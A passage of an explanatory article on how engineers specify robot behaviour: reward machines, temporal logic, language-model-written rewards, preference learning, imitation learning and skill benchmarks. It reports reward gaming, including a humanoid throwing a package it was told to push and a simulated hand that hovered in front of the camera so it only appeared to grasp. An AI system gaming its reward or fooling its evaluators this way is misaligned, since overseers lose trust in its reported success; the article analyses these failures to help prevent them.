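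A policy that resists one misleading cue may still follow another. In Gerigk and colleagues' experiments, camera angles did not mislead SmolVLA, a small VLA policy, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests it was one of the three policies that followed the scene instead of the request.

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations of different requests in the same scene. In the invented policy, even one demonstration of fetching milk in the sauce scene would rule out the weights 0.9 and 0.1, because they give the wrong answer there. No number of extra demonstrations of the usual pairings would rule them out. Real policies would need many demonstrations of unusual pairings, and nobody can record every reasonable request in every room.

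Simulated tests make some of these problems look worse than they would be for a robot with more varied training. LIBERO's scenes and tasks are so closely matched that a policy can do well in training while ignoring the instructions. Jiang and colleagues' trials on real robots show that the simulator's graphics don't cause the problem, but the trials cover only six scenes and two policies, both of which had also trained on demonstrations from the real setting. The study of what people leave out used simulation to test policies trained on DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots. The unfamiliar images may have lowered all the success rates, including the 38.0% for complete instructions. The differences between instructions are more reliable than the rates themselves, because each policy was tested in the same simulated scenes with every wording.

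## Automata, generated rewards and preferences as fuller objectives

Besides changing how a policy uses instructions it would otherwise ignore, engineers can put more of what they want into the objective before training starts. Depending on the method, a person supplies a sequence of events, a description, judgements of the robot's attempts or recordings of the wanted style, and each method leaves something different unstated.

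### Sequences of events

The usual reward for a four-legged robot gives it points for moving at the commanded speed and subtracts points for effort. DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024) point out in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* that such a reward does not specify a particular gait. In a trot, for example, the two diagonal pairs of feet alternate on the ground. A reward for putting down the correct pair depends on which pair was put down last, possibly many time steps earlier.

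Their solution is a *reward machine*, an automaton that supplies this memory. It consists of:

- a set of automaton states, including a starting state and, for tasks that end, one or more final states;
- a list of facts that can be true or false, such as "the front-left foot is touching the ground";
- a labelling function that determines which facts are true at each step;
- a transition rule that gives the next automaton state, based on the current one and the facts;
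- a rule that gives the reward for each transition.

The machine for a trot has two states, here called A and B:

| Current state | Feet on the ground | Feet in the air | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | front-left, back-right | front-right, back-left | B |
| B | front-right, back-left | front-left, back-right | A |

With any other combination of feet, the automaton stays in its current state. If R is the ordinary walking reward, the robot receives 1,000 × R on a step that changes the automaton state and R on every other step. The policy receives the automaton state along with the robot's sensor readings, so the reward is Markov again.

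DeFazio and colleagues trained six gaits this way, two of which they consider new. None needed more than five automaton states. When they removed the automaton state from the policy's inputs, every gait took longer to learn. Giving the policy its last 12 observations instead did not make up for the loss. All six policies worked on a real robot outdoors without further training.

The bonus also unintentionally rewarded stepping as fast as possible. If R were always 1, a robot that changed state every 12 time steps would earn 5,055 in 60 time steps, while one that changed state every six would earn 10,050. The researchers therefore added a minimum number of time steps between transitions, which a person can adjust while the robot walks. They also had to add a counter to the policy's inputs, because the reward now depended on the time since the last transition.

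The machine does not specify stride length, body height or how high the robot lifts its feet, apart from a threshold of 3 centimetres for counting a foot as in the air during training. A low shuffle and a high prance can therefore both follow the order of a trot. DeFazio and colleagues suggest controlling these details in future work.

For longer tasks, engineers can write a formula in *temporal logic* instead of drawing the automaton by hand. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed this kind of logic in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For the mug arm, a formula could be

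(¬placed U wiped) ∧ F placed ∧ G ¬kettle

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", U means "until", F means "eventually" and G means "always". The formula requires the arm to keep the mug off the shelf until it has wiped the shelf, eventually put the mug there, and never touch the kettle. For tasks that end, software can translate such a formula into an automaton. It can also detect contradictory requirements before anyone trains a robot on them.

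*Signal temporal logic* adds measured quantities and time limits. The formula G(tilt < 10°) requires a robot arm to keep a cup within 10° of level at all times. A largest tilt of 9° satisfies the formula with a margin of 1°, and a largest tilt of 12° violates it by 2°. A learner can try to increase this margin, which gives it more information than a pass or fail.

Temporal logic can describe manner only in terms of facts or quantities that somebody has defined. "G graceful" is a valid formula, but it is useless until someone supplies a test for grace. The formula for the mug also accepts every path and grip that meets its three requirements. Linear temporal logic, the most common version, describes one course of events at a time, so it cannot require the arm to remain *able* to reach the mug. Expressing that requirement takes a branching-time logic, which also covers what could happen.

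### Rewards that a language model writes

A person who cannot program can describe the wanted behaviour and let a language model write the reward code. In an early example, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), the person can also watch the resulting movement and ask for corrections over several rounds.

When a language model writes a reward in a single attempt, without corrections, the result can be badly wrong. In an experiment in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot. It chose the right three quantities, forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but combined them badly. The reward penalised the robot for walking faster than 1 metre per second and for standing taller than 1.2 metres, although the task allowed both, and it rewarded the robot for not walking at all.

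In Eureka, a system from 2023, a language model reads the task description and the simulator's code and writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each one, keeps the best function, and gives the model statistics about each reward term so that it can write better versions. The Eureka paper reports that its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

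*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) found that policies selected by success rate often reach the goal in ways that fit the instruction poorly. In one task, a simulated humanoid robot was told to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package there. The statistics Eureka relies on do not distinguish a thrown package from a pushed one if both reach the target.

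Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds a check of what the robot looks like as it works:

1. GPT-5, a model that can process both images and text, receives the instruction, the simulator's code and a picture of the scene. It divides the task into subtasks, such as standing behind the package.
2. GPT-5 writes four candidate reward functions for a tabletop task or eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of terms that reflect the subtasks.
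3. The system trains a policy on each candidate in simulation.
4. The system records three attempts by each policy. GPT-5 examines images and reward values from each attempt, scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score.
5. The system averages these scores and selects the reward whose policy has the highest average.
6. GPT-5 rewrites one subtask if the description was unclear, then writes new candidates that address the failures it found.

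Steps 3 to 6 make up one round, and a full search has five rounds.

In one round of the package task, the robot leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5. It then changed the reward for moving the package forward to

new reward = old reward × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

where each contact value runs from 0 to 1. A robot with contact values of 0.9 and 0.1 now keeps only a tenth of the reward. Over the whole search, the robot's behaviour came to fit the instruction much better, although it had already been delivering the package reliably by the second round.

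The instruction in this example requires contact but does not mention hands, so a robot that leans on the package arguably obeys it. GPT-5 added the requirement to use both hands. The addition is useful if the person had taken this for granted, but someone who only wanted the package moved might not care, or might prefer the robot to use its torso for a heavy load.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, which they ran with the same language model and computing budget, and with two kinds of human-written reward. The "detailed" rewards included terms for progress, while the "success only" rewards paid 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The simulator determined whether each attempt succeeded. A different model, GPT-4.1, watched videos and rated how well the robot followed the instruction, which the researchers call *alignment*. Both measures in the table run from 0 to 1:

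| Reward | Alignment, 12 tabletop tasks | Success, 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment, 4 humanoid tasks | Success, 4 humanoid tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human, detailed | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Human, success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On the package task, Eureka's policies succeeded 95% of the time but scored only 0.29 for alignment. RDA's policies always succeeded and scored 0.67. Looking at the attempts made the biggest difference. Adding this step to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 in a test on the package task and a task of plugging in a charger.

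The alignment scores are not fully reliable, however. On a basketball task, RDA's policies received a perfect 1.00 for alignment but never passed the simulator's test for success. GPT-4.1 was supposed to give its top rating only when the robot achieved the goal, so either it missed the failures or the simulator's test was wrong. RDA still leads without basketball, though its average alignment on the humanoid tasks falls to 0.60 and Eureka's to 0.46. Each task had only three training runs, so small differences in the scores are weak evidence.

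The search also takes a lot of computation, with one humanoid task requiring 240 to 360 hours of graphics-processor time. GPT-5 can correct only errors that show up in the images or the simulator's data. If the simulated package cannot break and no reward term measures force, a robot that would crush a real package's contents could get a perfect score.

### Comparisons and corrections

*Preference learning* trains a reward function on people's judgements of which of two attempts is better. The standard formula comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the learned function gives to two recorded attempts, then

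Pr(person prefers A) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)]

For example, if A receives 3 points and B receives 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 88%. Training adjusts the reward function to make the person's choices more probable. The error, −log Pr(choice), is 0.13 if the person chooses A and 2.13 if they choose B. If they choose B, training reduces the difference between the two totals. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward.

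In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People compared about 900 pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour. Nobody had to describe a backflip in terms of joint angles. The comparisons had to continue during training, because the policy's behaviour kept changing in ways that earlier comparisons had not covered. In the video game Pong, when the researchers collected all the comparisons before training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

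A comparison does not record why a person chose one attempt over the other. If one attempt is faster and the other gentler, a person who judges by speed half the time and by gentleness the other half will choose each equally often. The formula then gives both attempts the same reward, as it would for a person with no preference. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that binary preferences combine competing ideas of quality into one ambiguous signal.

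Researchers have therefore tried to get more information from each judgement. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), a person watches one attempt and suggests an improvement in one respect, such as "move farther from the stove". The system was trained on pairs of attempts, each pair with a description of how the two differ, so it can connect the remark to a change in movement. It uses each person's remarks to learn what they prefer.

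*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people add an explanation to each comparison. A language model uses the explanation to identify the moments that mattered, which the learner would otherwise need many more comparisons to work out. *From Words to Rewards* (Urcelay and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn written feedback into labels for individual states. In tests with human participants, this method needed fewer interactions than the comparison methods.

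*ROSETTA* (Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead turns each of a person's remarks directly into new reward code. The person watches the robot and says what they want next, which may refine the task or replace it. One language model uses the robot's last attempt and the person's earlier remarks to work out what the new remark refers to, then divides the new task into stages. A second model writes several versions of the reward. After training, the person watches videos of the resulting policies and chooses one.

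In one example, someone says, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The new code subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever a measured speed is above 0.02. The person did not choose these numbers and does not need to see them, because they can judge the result by watching a video of the robot. However, the video shows only the situations that were recorded, so they cannot tell from it how the robot will treat a heavier ball.

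Srivastava and colleagues tested the system on 116 requests from paid participants. The requests came in sequences of two to four and were for simulated arms that moved balls, cubes and household objects. The policies succeeded 87% of the time on average, and participants were satisfied with the result for 86% of requests. The system did better than Eureka and a similar program, Text2Reward, except on requests to correct a fault. Each program had only one round to respond. This put Eureka and Text2Reward at a disadvantage, because they are designed to improve a reward over several rounds.

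Removing the step that interprets each remark sometimes raised the success rate. Without it, the system often made only small changes to the old reward, so the robot succeeded at a task the person no longer wanted. As with the thrown package, success did not reliably show that the robot had done what the person asked.

The figures also depend on the researchers' limits on what people could request. For example, they ruled out requests that refer to the past, such as pausing 2 centimetres above the ball before continuing down. The most successful policies for that request paused above the ball and never moved on, because the reward did not record that the pause had happened. A reward machine would record it by using one state for "has not paused yet" and another for "has paused".

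### Style from recorded motion

Engineers can show a robot how to move by giving it recordings of people or animals. In the simplest method, the robot earns reward for matching a recording moment by moment. DeFazio and colleagues object that such recordings take a lot of work to obtain and restrict the robot to one trajectory.

*Adversarial motion priors*, which Xue Bin Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021 for animated characters, loosen this restriction. A classifier D looks at how the body moves from one time step to the next. It learns to output 1 for movements from the recordings and −1 for movements from the policy. The policy then earns a style reward of

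r_style = max[0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4]

A movement that the classifier classifies as recorded earns a reward of 1, one for which it outputs 0 earns 0.75, and one that it confidently classifies as the policy's earns 0. The total reward is a weighted sum of this style reward and a task reward. As the policy's movements become more realistic, the classifier keeps training to distinguish them from the recordings.

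This policy can combine movements in a new order to reach a goal that no recording shows, unlike one that copies recorded actions. A humanoid robot could walk to any target in the style of a few short clips.

The method uses recordings because engineers can show a natural walk without being able to state what makes it natural. However, the recordings do not indicate which of their features count as style. If they all come from one actor with a stiff left knee, the classifier can learn to reward that stiffness. The policy can also earn a high style reward by using only a few of the recorded movements, because the reward does not measure variety. The engineer also has to decide what the classifier observes. If it receives joint angles but no forces, it may mistake a heavy footfall for a light one.

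The classifier is a neural network, so an engineer cannot easily read what it rewards. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for reward code that explains an expert's recorded behaviour. People can inspect this code and might notice a term for a stiff knee, but the code is only one of many rewards that fit the recordings.

### Connecting words to movements and drives

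Some researchers try to make a policy more sensitive to small differences in its instructions, rather than turning the instructions into a reward. For example, "push the block 10 centimetres" and "push the block 12 centimetres" are nearly identical but require different movements. In *Text-to-3D Policy*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy that could find its target from either the scene or the instruction. It succeeded about 55% of the time whether or not the instruction included the target. When only the instruction gave the target, it succeeded 12.7% of the time.

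The method trains a text encoder to match whole sentences with whole demonstrations, and individual words with the parts of a demonstration they affect. In simulation, adding the word-level matching raised the success rate on instructions not seen in training by 11 to 14 percentage points. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 65.0%. The new instructions varied familiar tasks, for example by asking for a different distance or position. Details left out of an instruction, such as how hard to push, still come from the demonstrations.

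*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) turns a person's wishes into part of a robot's motivation. Here, a *drive* is a function that measures how urgently the robot needs to satisfy some purpose. A language model discusses a vague request with the person until they agree that it has understood. It then lists the results to achieve, such as having an object in the hand, and gives each a weight. Another language model writes a drive for each result. The drive is zero once the robot has achieved the result and increases the further the robot is from achieving it.

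The person can check the restated request before the robot acts, which should prevent some misunderstandings. But the drives specify only results, and the system deliberately leaves the robot to discover the skills that achieve them, so it narrows down what the robot should do much more than how.

### Does every new term open a loophole?

A common objection to all these additions is that each new term, such as the bonus for changing gait states, gives the robot another way to earn reward without doing what people wanted. In the RDA experiments, rewards for catching a basketball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it.

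For example, suppose the mug arm earns 1 for shelving a full cup, which takes 50 steps, and an engineer adds 0.01 for every step in which the cup is level. Without discounting, an arm that keeps the cup level and shelves it earns 1.5, while an arm that holds it level in mid-air until a time limit of 200 steps earns 2.

The engineer could give a reward only at the end, and only if the cup is on the shelf, and set it equal to the share of steps in which the cup was level. Hovering until the time limit then gets no reward, but the change creates a smaller loophole. An arm that tilts the cup for 10 of its 50 steps receives 0.80, and it can raise this to 0.95 by holding the cup level for another 150 steps on the way.

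Some additions don't have this effect. The engineer could keep the original reward of 1 but give it only if the cup never tilts by more than 10°. This rule only removes reward from behaviour that used to earn it, so behaviour that earned nothing before still earns nothing. Potential-based bonuses are also safe, because they leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The objection is therefore wrong as a general claim, but it is a fair warning about bonuses that the robot can collect without finishing the task.

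However, strict requirements make the reward sparser, a problem that engineers often add bonuses to avoid. They also leave existing loopholes open. If a robot may no longer throw a package, for instance, it may learn to kick it.

Watching the robot and correcting its reward can fix loopholes that nobody foresaw, as supporters of RDA and preference learning can argue, but only if the observer notices them. In another of OpenAI's experiments from 2017, people judged a simulated robot hand by video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Repeated revision can also preserve mistakes. In one ROSETTA sequence, the code for picking up an apple set the gripper's target 10 centimetres too high. The robot happened to learn the task anyway, so the error carried over into the next reward, and with that reward the robot never lowered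 its gripper far enough.

Engineers can look for such failures with a measure that wasn't used to design or select the reward. Lee and colleagues partly did this by using GPT-4.1 to judge policies that GPT-5 had helped train, but both models relied on images. For the package task, the force on the package would be a more independent measure, because a robot that looks gentle on video could still be pressing too hard.

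## Passing on a skill by example, by copying or as a written procedure

People can pass on an existing skill instead of writing an objective. A person who shelves mugs well can show the robot how. Engineers can also copy the skill from another robot, or write it as a procedure for an agent with suitable tools. The learner then picks up details that nobody has to state, along with the source's faults.

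### Imitation without a goal

*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did at each moment. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe its simplest form, which amounts to minimising

L(π) = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

The sum runs over every recorded step, where oₜ is what the robot observed, aₜ is what the demonstrator did, and π(aₜ | oₜ) is the probability the policy gives that action. The formula has no term for the mug or the shelf. If the recordings showed people dropping mugs, the same training would produce a policy that drops them. The goal affects training only through the engineers' choice of recordings, since they normally keep the successful ones.

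The loss also doesn't reflect which details matter. A common version for continuous movement adds up the squared distances between the predicted and recorded motions. Suppose one arm is 2 millimetres off at each of 50 steps, while another is perfect for 49 steps but 14 millimetres off when its fingers close on the handle. Their losses are 50 × 2² = 200 and 14² = 196, so the second arm counts as the better imitator, although it is more likely to miss the handle.

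A recording contains technique that the demonstrator never thought to mention, along with any bad habits. In a simulated task of opening a drawer, Lazzati and colleagues found that demonstrators paused when the gripper reached the handle, perhaps to make sure of the grasp. The pause is part of the skill if that was the reason, but a bad habit if people were merely slow to reverse the controls. The training loss is the same in both cases, so the policy learns to pause.

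A policy that receives only the current image cannot copy the pause properly. Suppose the demonstrator waits for nine steps and moves on the tenth, while the image stays the same. The policy then learns to move with a probability of 0.1 at each step. One time in ten it moves immediately, perhaps before the grasp is secure, and about 4% of the time it is still waiting after 30 steps.

### How small errors grow

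A policy's mistakes can take it into situations that the demonstrator never met, where it has learned nothing about what to do. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the resulting damage. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

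J is the expected total cost of an attempt lasting T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The demonstrator's policy is π\*, and ε is how often the learner departs from it in situations the demonstrator meets. T is squared because each of the T steps is a chance to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to T steps.

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the arm makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps on average. Under the bound, the extra cost can be at most 10. If the arm never recovered from its first mistake and every step from then on had a cost of 1, the expected cost would be 4.9. If each mistake added a cost of 1 only at the step where it happened, the expected cost would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps would nearly quadruple the first figure, to 18.8, and double the second, to 0.2.

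Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, an expert labels each situation it reached with the correct action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where u is the most one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε now refers to situations the learner itself meets. If an expert can always recover at a cost of 5, the extra cost in the 100-step example is about 0.5. DAgger worked well in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. With a real robot arm, however, a person would have to say how they would move it while the learner was moving it.

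Some imitation problems reach the quadratic bound, but not all do. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the number of demonstrations a learner needs need not grow with the length of the task if the learner uses the logarithmic loss above, the same network controls every step, and the total reward for an attempt stays within a fixed range, as it does when an attempt simply succeeds or fails. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy. In the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert. Quadratic growth can return when each step has its own reward and the expert's actions vary, as a person's usually do.

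Copying errors can build up faster when movement is continuous. Suppose an error in the arm's position carries over in full to the next step, and the policy responds by adding an error of the same size, plus a copying error of 0.1 millimetres. The total error then slightly more than doubles at each step and passes 10 centimetres after ten steps. Lazzati and colleagues prove that losses can grow as 2ᵀ over T steps. Growth is much slower, roughly quadratic, when the policy's commands specify positions directly.

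Most current robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a series of actions from one observation and carry out several before observing again. With chunks of k actions, the policy responds to its own position error only once per chunk, so the error grows by a factor of about k + 1 per chunk. Over 20 steps, the error grows by a factor of about a million without chunks and 11² = 121 with chunks of ten. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that if the robot's dynamics are stable enough, sufficiently long chunks keep the error bounded however long the task is.

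Lazzati and colleagues compared three ways of using the same kind of demonstrations in simulation. The third predicts one action at a time, but from an observation several steps old:

| Tasks | One action from the latest observation | Chunks | One action from an older observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| LIBERO-10 (ten multi-stage tasks) | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
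| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Old observations let the policy reproduce a pause, because the image from before the pause shows that enough time has passed. They also come from earlier in the attempt, when less error had built up. On the tool task, chunks had a further advantage, which the researchers attribute to combining predictions from observations of different ages. Choosing the age at random at each step raised success on that task to 71.8%. But a policy that acts on an old observation cannot respond to a mug that has just started to slip, so using old observations to copy smooth movements may slow its recovery.

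### Collecting demonstrations in 2026

In *teleoperation*, a long-standing method, a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the robot's state and camera images. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that this records movements the robot can make. But every recording requires a robot and an operator, who often cannot feel what the gripper touches. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data is useful.

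Companies are therefore also recording people doing tasks themselves, without robots. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a startup, Shift, that offered New Yorkers free apartment cleaning in May 2026. Its cleaners wore baseball caps with cameras under the brims, and the company planned to sell the recordings. Other firms have people do everyday tasks in gloves or exoskeletons that make them move more like robots and record their actions in detail. The largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks holds only 3,500 hours of demonstrations.

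The way a skill is recorded affects which parts of it the data contain. Video from a camera on a cleaner's cap shows where the cleaner's hands go but not how hard they press, and the hands have joints that the robot lacks. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* rates such video high for diversity and ease of collection but low for closeness to the robot's hardware. It gives teleoperation the opposite ratings, and Skild AI says it combines data from all the main sources.

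### A video as the instruction

Skild AI's S1, which the company later trained to play soccer, takes a video of a task instead of a written instruction. During training, S1 has to predict a robot's actions with only a demonstration to show what the task is. The demonstration may be filmed in a different room, from a different angle or with a different body, so copying its movements directly would often fail. After training, S1 can perform a new task when given a new video, without any change to its weights.

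Skild AI's most striking example is potting a plant. The company says its team spent six minutes recording a single video of a person doing this, and had the robot working on its own five minutes later. It also says that S1 had never trained on this task or on cooking pancakes. The company's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, told Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, that the team searched all its data for any example of flipping and found none.

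Skild AI also reports a controlled comparison between policies prompted by video and by language, trained on the same data. With 1,000 hours of data, the language-prompted policy did better on familiar tasks, at 53% to 43%. With 100,000 hours, the video-prompted policy succeeded at 66% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for the language-prompted one. The company estimates that one video was as effective as further training on about 380 demonstrations. Further training on 2,000 demonstrations did better than the video, reaching 86%.

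These percentages are for single steps, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the next step. If a task had five steps and each succeeded independently 66% of the time, the robot would complete it without help about 13% of the time. All the figures come from the company's own tests. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* notes that there are no public weights and no technical report, so outsiders cannot check them. Pathak said that S1 is not quite ready for people's homes.

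If the comparison holds up, it supports the idea that an example can convey what a sentence leaves out. Skild AI argues that an instruction allows many ways of doing a task, while a demonstration picks one. But the company also says S1 treats the video as a specification of the goal, not a trajectory to reproduce. When a person in one video dropped an egg too early and made a mess, S1 performed the step with a controlled motion. When another video showed a watering can and only a cup of water was available, S1 used the cup.

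These substitutions are useful, but the videos do not show which features may change. Someone who shelves a mug by its handle may consider the handle essential because the mug is hot, or may just find it convenient. S1 has to infer which from its training. A single video therefore doesn't fully specify the skill either, although it usually leaves fewer possibilities open than "put the mug on the shelf". A second video with a different grip, or a written note about the heat, would narrow them further.

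### Copying a policy to another robot

Between two identical robots, an engineer can simply copy the weights. When the second robot has a smaller computer or different sensors, engineers can use *policy distillation*, in which a trained policy, the teacher, provides the answers for a new one, the student. A typical loss is

L = average over s of Σ π_T(a | s) log[π_T(a | s) / π_S(a | s)]

The sum covers the possible actions a in situation s, and π_T and π_S are the probabilities with which the teacher and student choose each action. If the teacher grips the handle 70% of the time and the rim 30%, a student that chooses each grip half of the time has a loss of 0.08. The loss is zero only when the student's proportions match the teacher's. A recording of one attempt would show only one of the two grips.

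A machine teacher can also label any situation the student reaches with almost no extra work, which makes DAgger far more practical than with a human teacher. But the student learns only what the teacher does in the situations tried, including the teacher's mistakes. If those situations never include a slipping mug, the student may not learn how the teacher recovers from one, even if it matches the teacher everywhere else.

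A student sometimes needs a skill that its teacher lacked. Engineers often train a walking teacher in a simulator that gives it the exact friction of the ground, then train a student that has only a real robot's sensors. To imitate the teacher, the student has to work out how slippery the ground is from how its feet have been moving, even though nobody has labelled that ability as something to copy.

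A different body causes more trouble, as the three-link arm shows. With links of length 1 at angles of −60°, 0° and 60°, its tip touches the point (2, 0) and its lowest joint is 0.87 below the base. If an arm with links of length 1.2 copies these angles, its tip overshoots to (2.4, 0). The longer arm can reach (2, 0) with angles of about −70.5°, 0° and 70.5°, but its lowest joint is then 1.13 below the base. A wall 1 unit below the base would block this posture, although it would not touch the original arm.

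Because human and robot bodies differ, the target and the order of the steps carry over more easily than joint movements, clearances and forces. In *Human-Centric Intelligence in the Era of Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey ways to deal with this mismatch, such as converting a person's movements into ones a robot can make, but they still regard the mismatch as a central challenge.

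Training on many bodies seems to help a robot policy learn from videos of people. In December 2025, researchers at the robotics company Physical Intelligence and elsewhere reported on VLA policies trained on both robot data and such videos. In situations that only the human videos covered, adding them nearly doubled performance, provided that the policy had already trained on a wide enough variety of scenes, tasks and robots. The policy still needed robot data to connect people's actions to its own motors.

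Skild AI tested a related change by placing objects so that the robot had to switch arms for half of its actions. The language-prompted policy's performance fell by up to three times as much as the video-prompted policy's. But switching arms is a small change compared with a new gripper, and the video-prompted policy still did significantly worse when the video showed the task being done with the opposite arm from the one the robot needed.

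### Adding a reward to an imitated skill

Demonstrations and rewards can make up for each other's weaknesses. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to hammer a nail. Rewarding only success did not work. With extra rewards for progress, the hand learned in 50 hours but held the hammer awkwardly, partly because the simulated friction was inaccurate. When the researchers also used 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered with better technique.

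The demonstrations gave the learner some early successes for the reward to reinforce, and they drew it towards a human grip when the simulator allowed strange ones. The reward let the hand improve by practising, which imitation alone does not allow.

In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a method of this kind for VLA policies, called RECAP. The robot first learns from demonstrations. It then practises the task, while people sometimes take over to correct it. It loses 1 point for each step and many more if the attempt fails. A second network learns to predict how many points the robot will go on to lose from each situation, and the system uses these predictions to label actions as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on both kinds of action with their labels, and in use it always receives the label for better actions. The company reported that RECAP more than doubled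 the rate at which the robot completed some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

A reward that penalizes both time and failure can separate technique from habit, which imitation cannot do, and nobody has to know in advance which is which. Suppose a robot arm has learned to pause for ten steps after gripping a mug, and the reward subtracts one point for each step and 500 points for a failure. The pause loses 10 points per attempt, so it is worth keeping if it prevents a failure in at least one attempt in 50. If it prevents fewer, practice should gradually shorten it.

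The same pressure can also remove technique that the reward does not measure. If the demonstrators lowered each mug gently, but a quicker movement makes a loud knock without breaking anything, the reward favours the quicker movement. Engineers can limit this by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations during practice, but that also preserves the bad habits. To keep the gentleness and remove the pause, they would have to add a measure of impact to the reward or have people judge the result.

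### Written advice and tools that act

A language model that controls a robot can receive a skill as a document. *Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) packages skills for such agents, each with a name, a description, instructions, and optional scripts, reference texts and settings. Of its 250 skills, 133 are *action skills*, which move the robot through a VLA policy or a program. Another 20 are *perception skills*, which locate objects or suggest grasps. The other 97 are *experience skills*, which contain only advice on planning, checking and recovery.

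Written advice alone does not enable an agent to move a robot. One automatic search for relevant skills supplied no action skill for seven of the benchmark's tasks, and in all seven the agent never moved the robot and the task failed. A document about grasping a bottle may closely match the words "grasp the bottle" and still leave the agent unable to grasp it.

The benchmark uses 100 simulated tasks based on LIBERO-PRO, with altered instructions, objects, goals and layouts. The researchers compared agents that used the robot's basic controls with agents that could act only through the supplied skills:

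| Agent | Basic controls | Supplied skills only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 63% |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% |

The skills raised the first three agents' success by 19 to 52 percentage points. With the skills, all three completed 41.7% of the long, multi-stage tasks, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had completed none without them. GPT-6 Astra completed 70.8% of the long tasks with basic controls but 37.5% with the skills. The tasks were therefore possible with that robot, and much of the limit came from the skills or how agents had to use them.

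When GPT-6 Astra could use, change or ignore the skills while keeping its basic controls, it succeeded 85% of the time. The researchers suggest the model may already have learned much of what the skills offer, so that their main use is to save effort. Acting only through skills cut its average time from 20.5 minutes to 3.4 minutes. Each result comes from a single run of the 100 tasks, so the small differences among the four scores with skills mean little, but the fall from 92% to 61% is too large to dismiss.

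Choosing the right skills mattered as much as having them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 36% to 77% of the tasks, depending on which skills were selected from the collection. The best selection was a fixed set of only ten skills from an existing system for combining a VLA policy with other tools. However, tasks took about three times as long with this set as with the one GPT-5.6 Sol chose for itself.

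### What a control program makes explicit

Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write programs that combine perception and control. A program for the mug arm might run as follows:

1. Find the mug in the camera image.
2. Ask a grasping network for a grip on the handle.
3. Move there and close the gripper.
4. If the fingers have met, the gripper is empty, so return to step 1.
5. Carry the mug to the shelf and open the gripper.

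A reader can see from the program that the arm will detect a missed grasp and that no step protects the kettle. Adding such a step takes one line of text. But the program does not define a mug or a secure grip, because steps 1 and 2 use learned networks to identify the mug and assess the grip.

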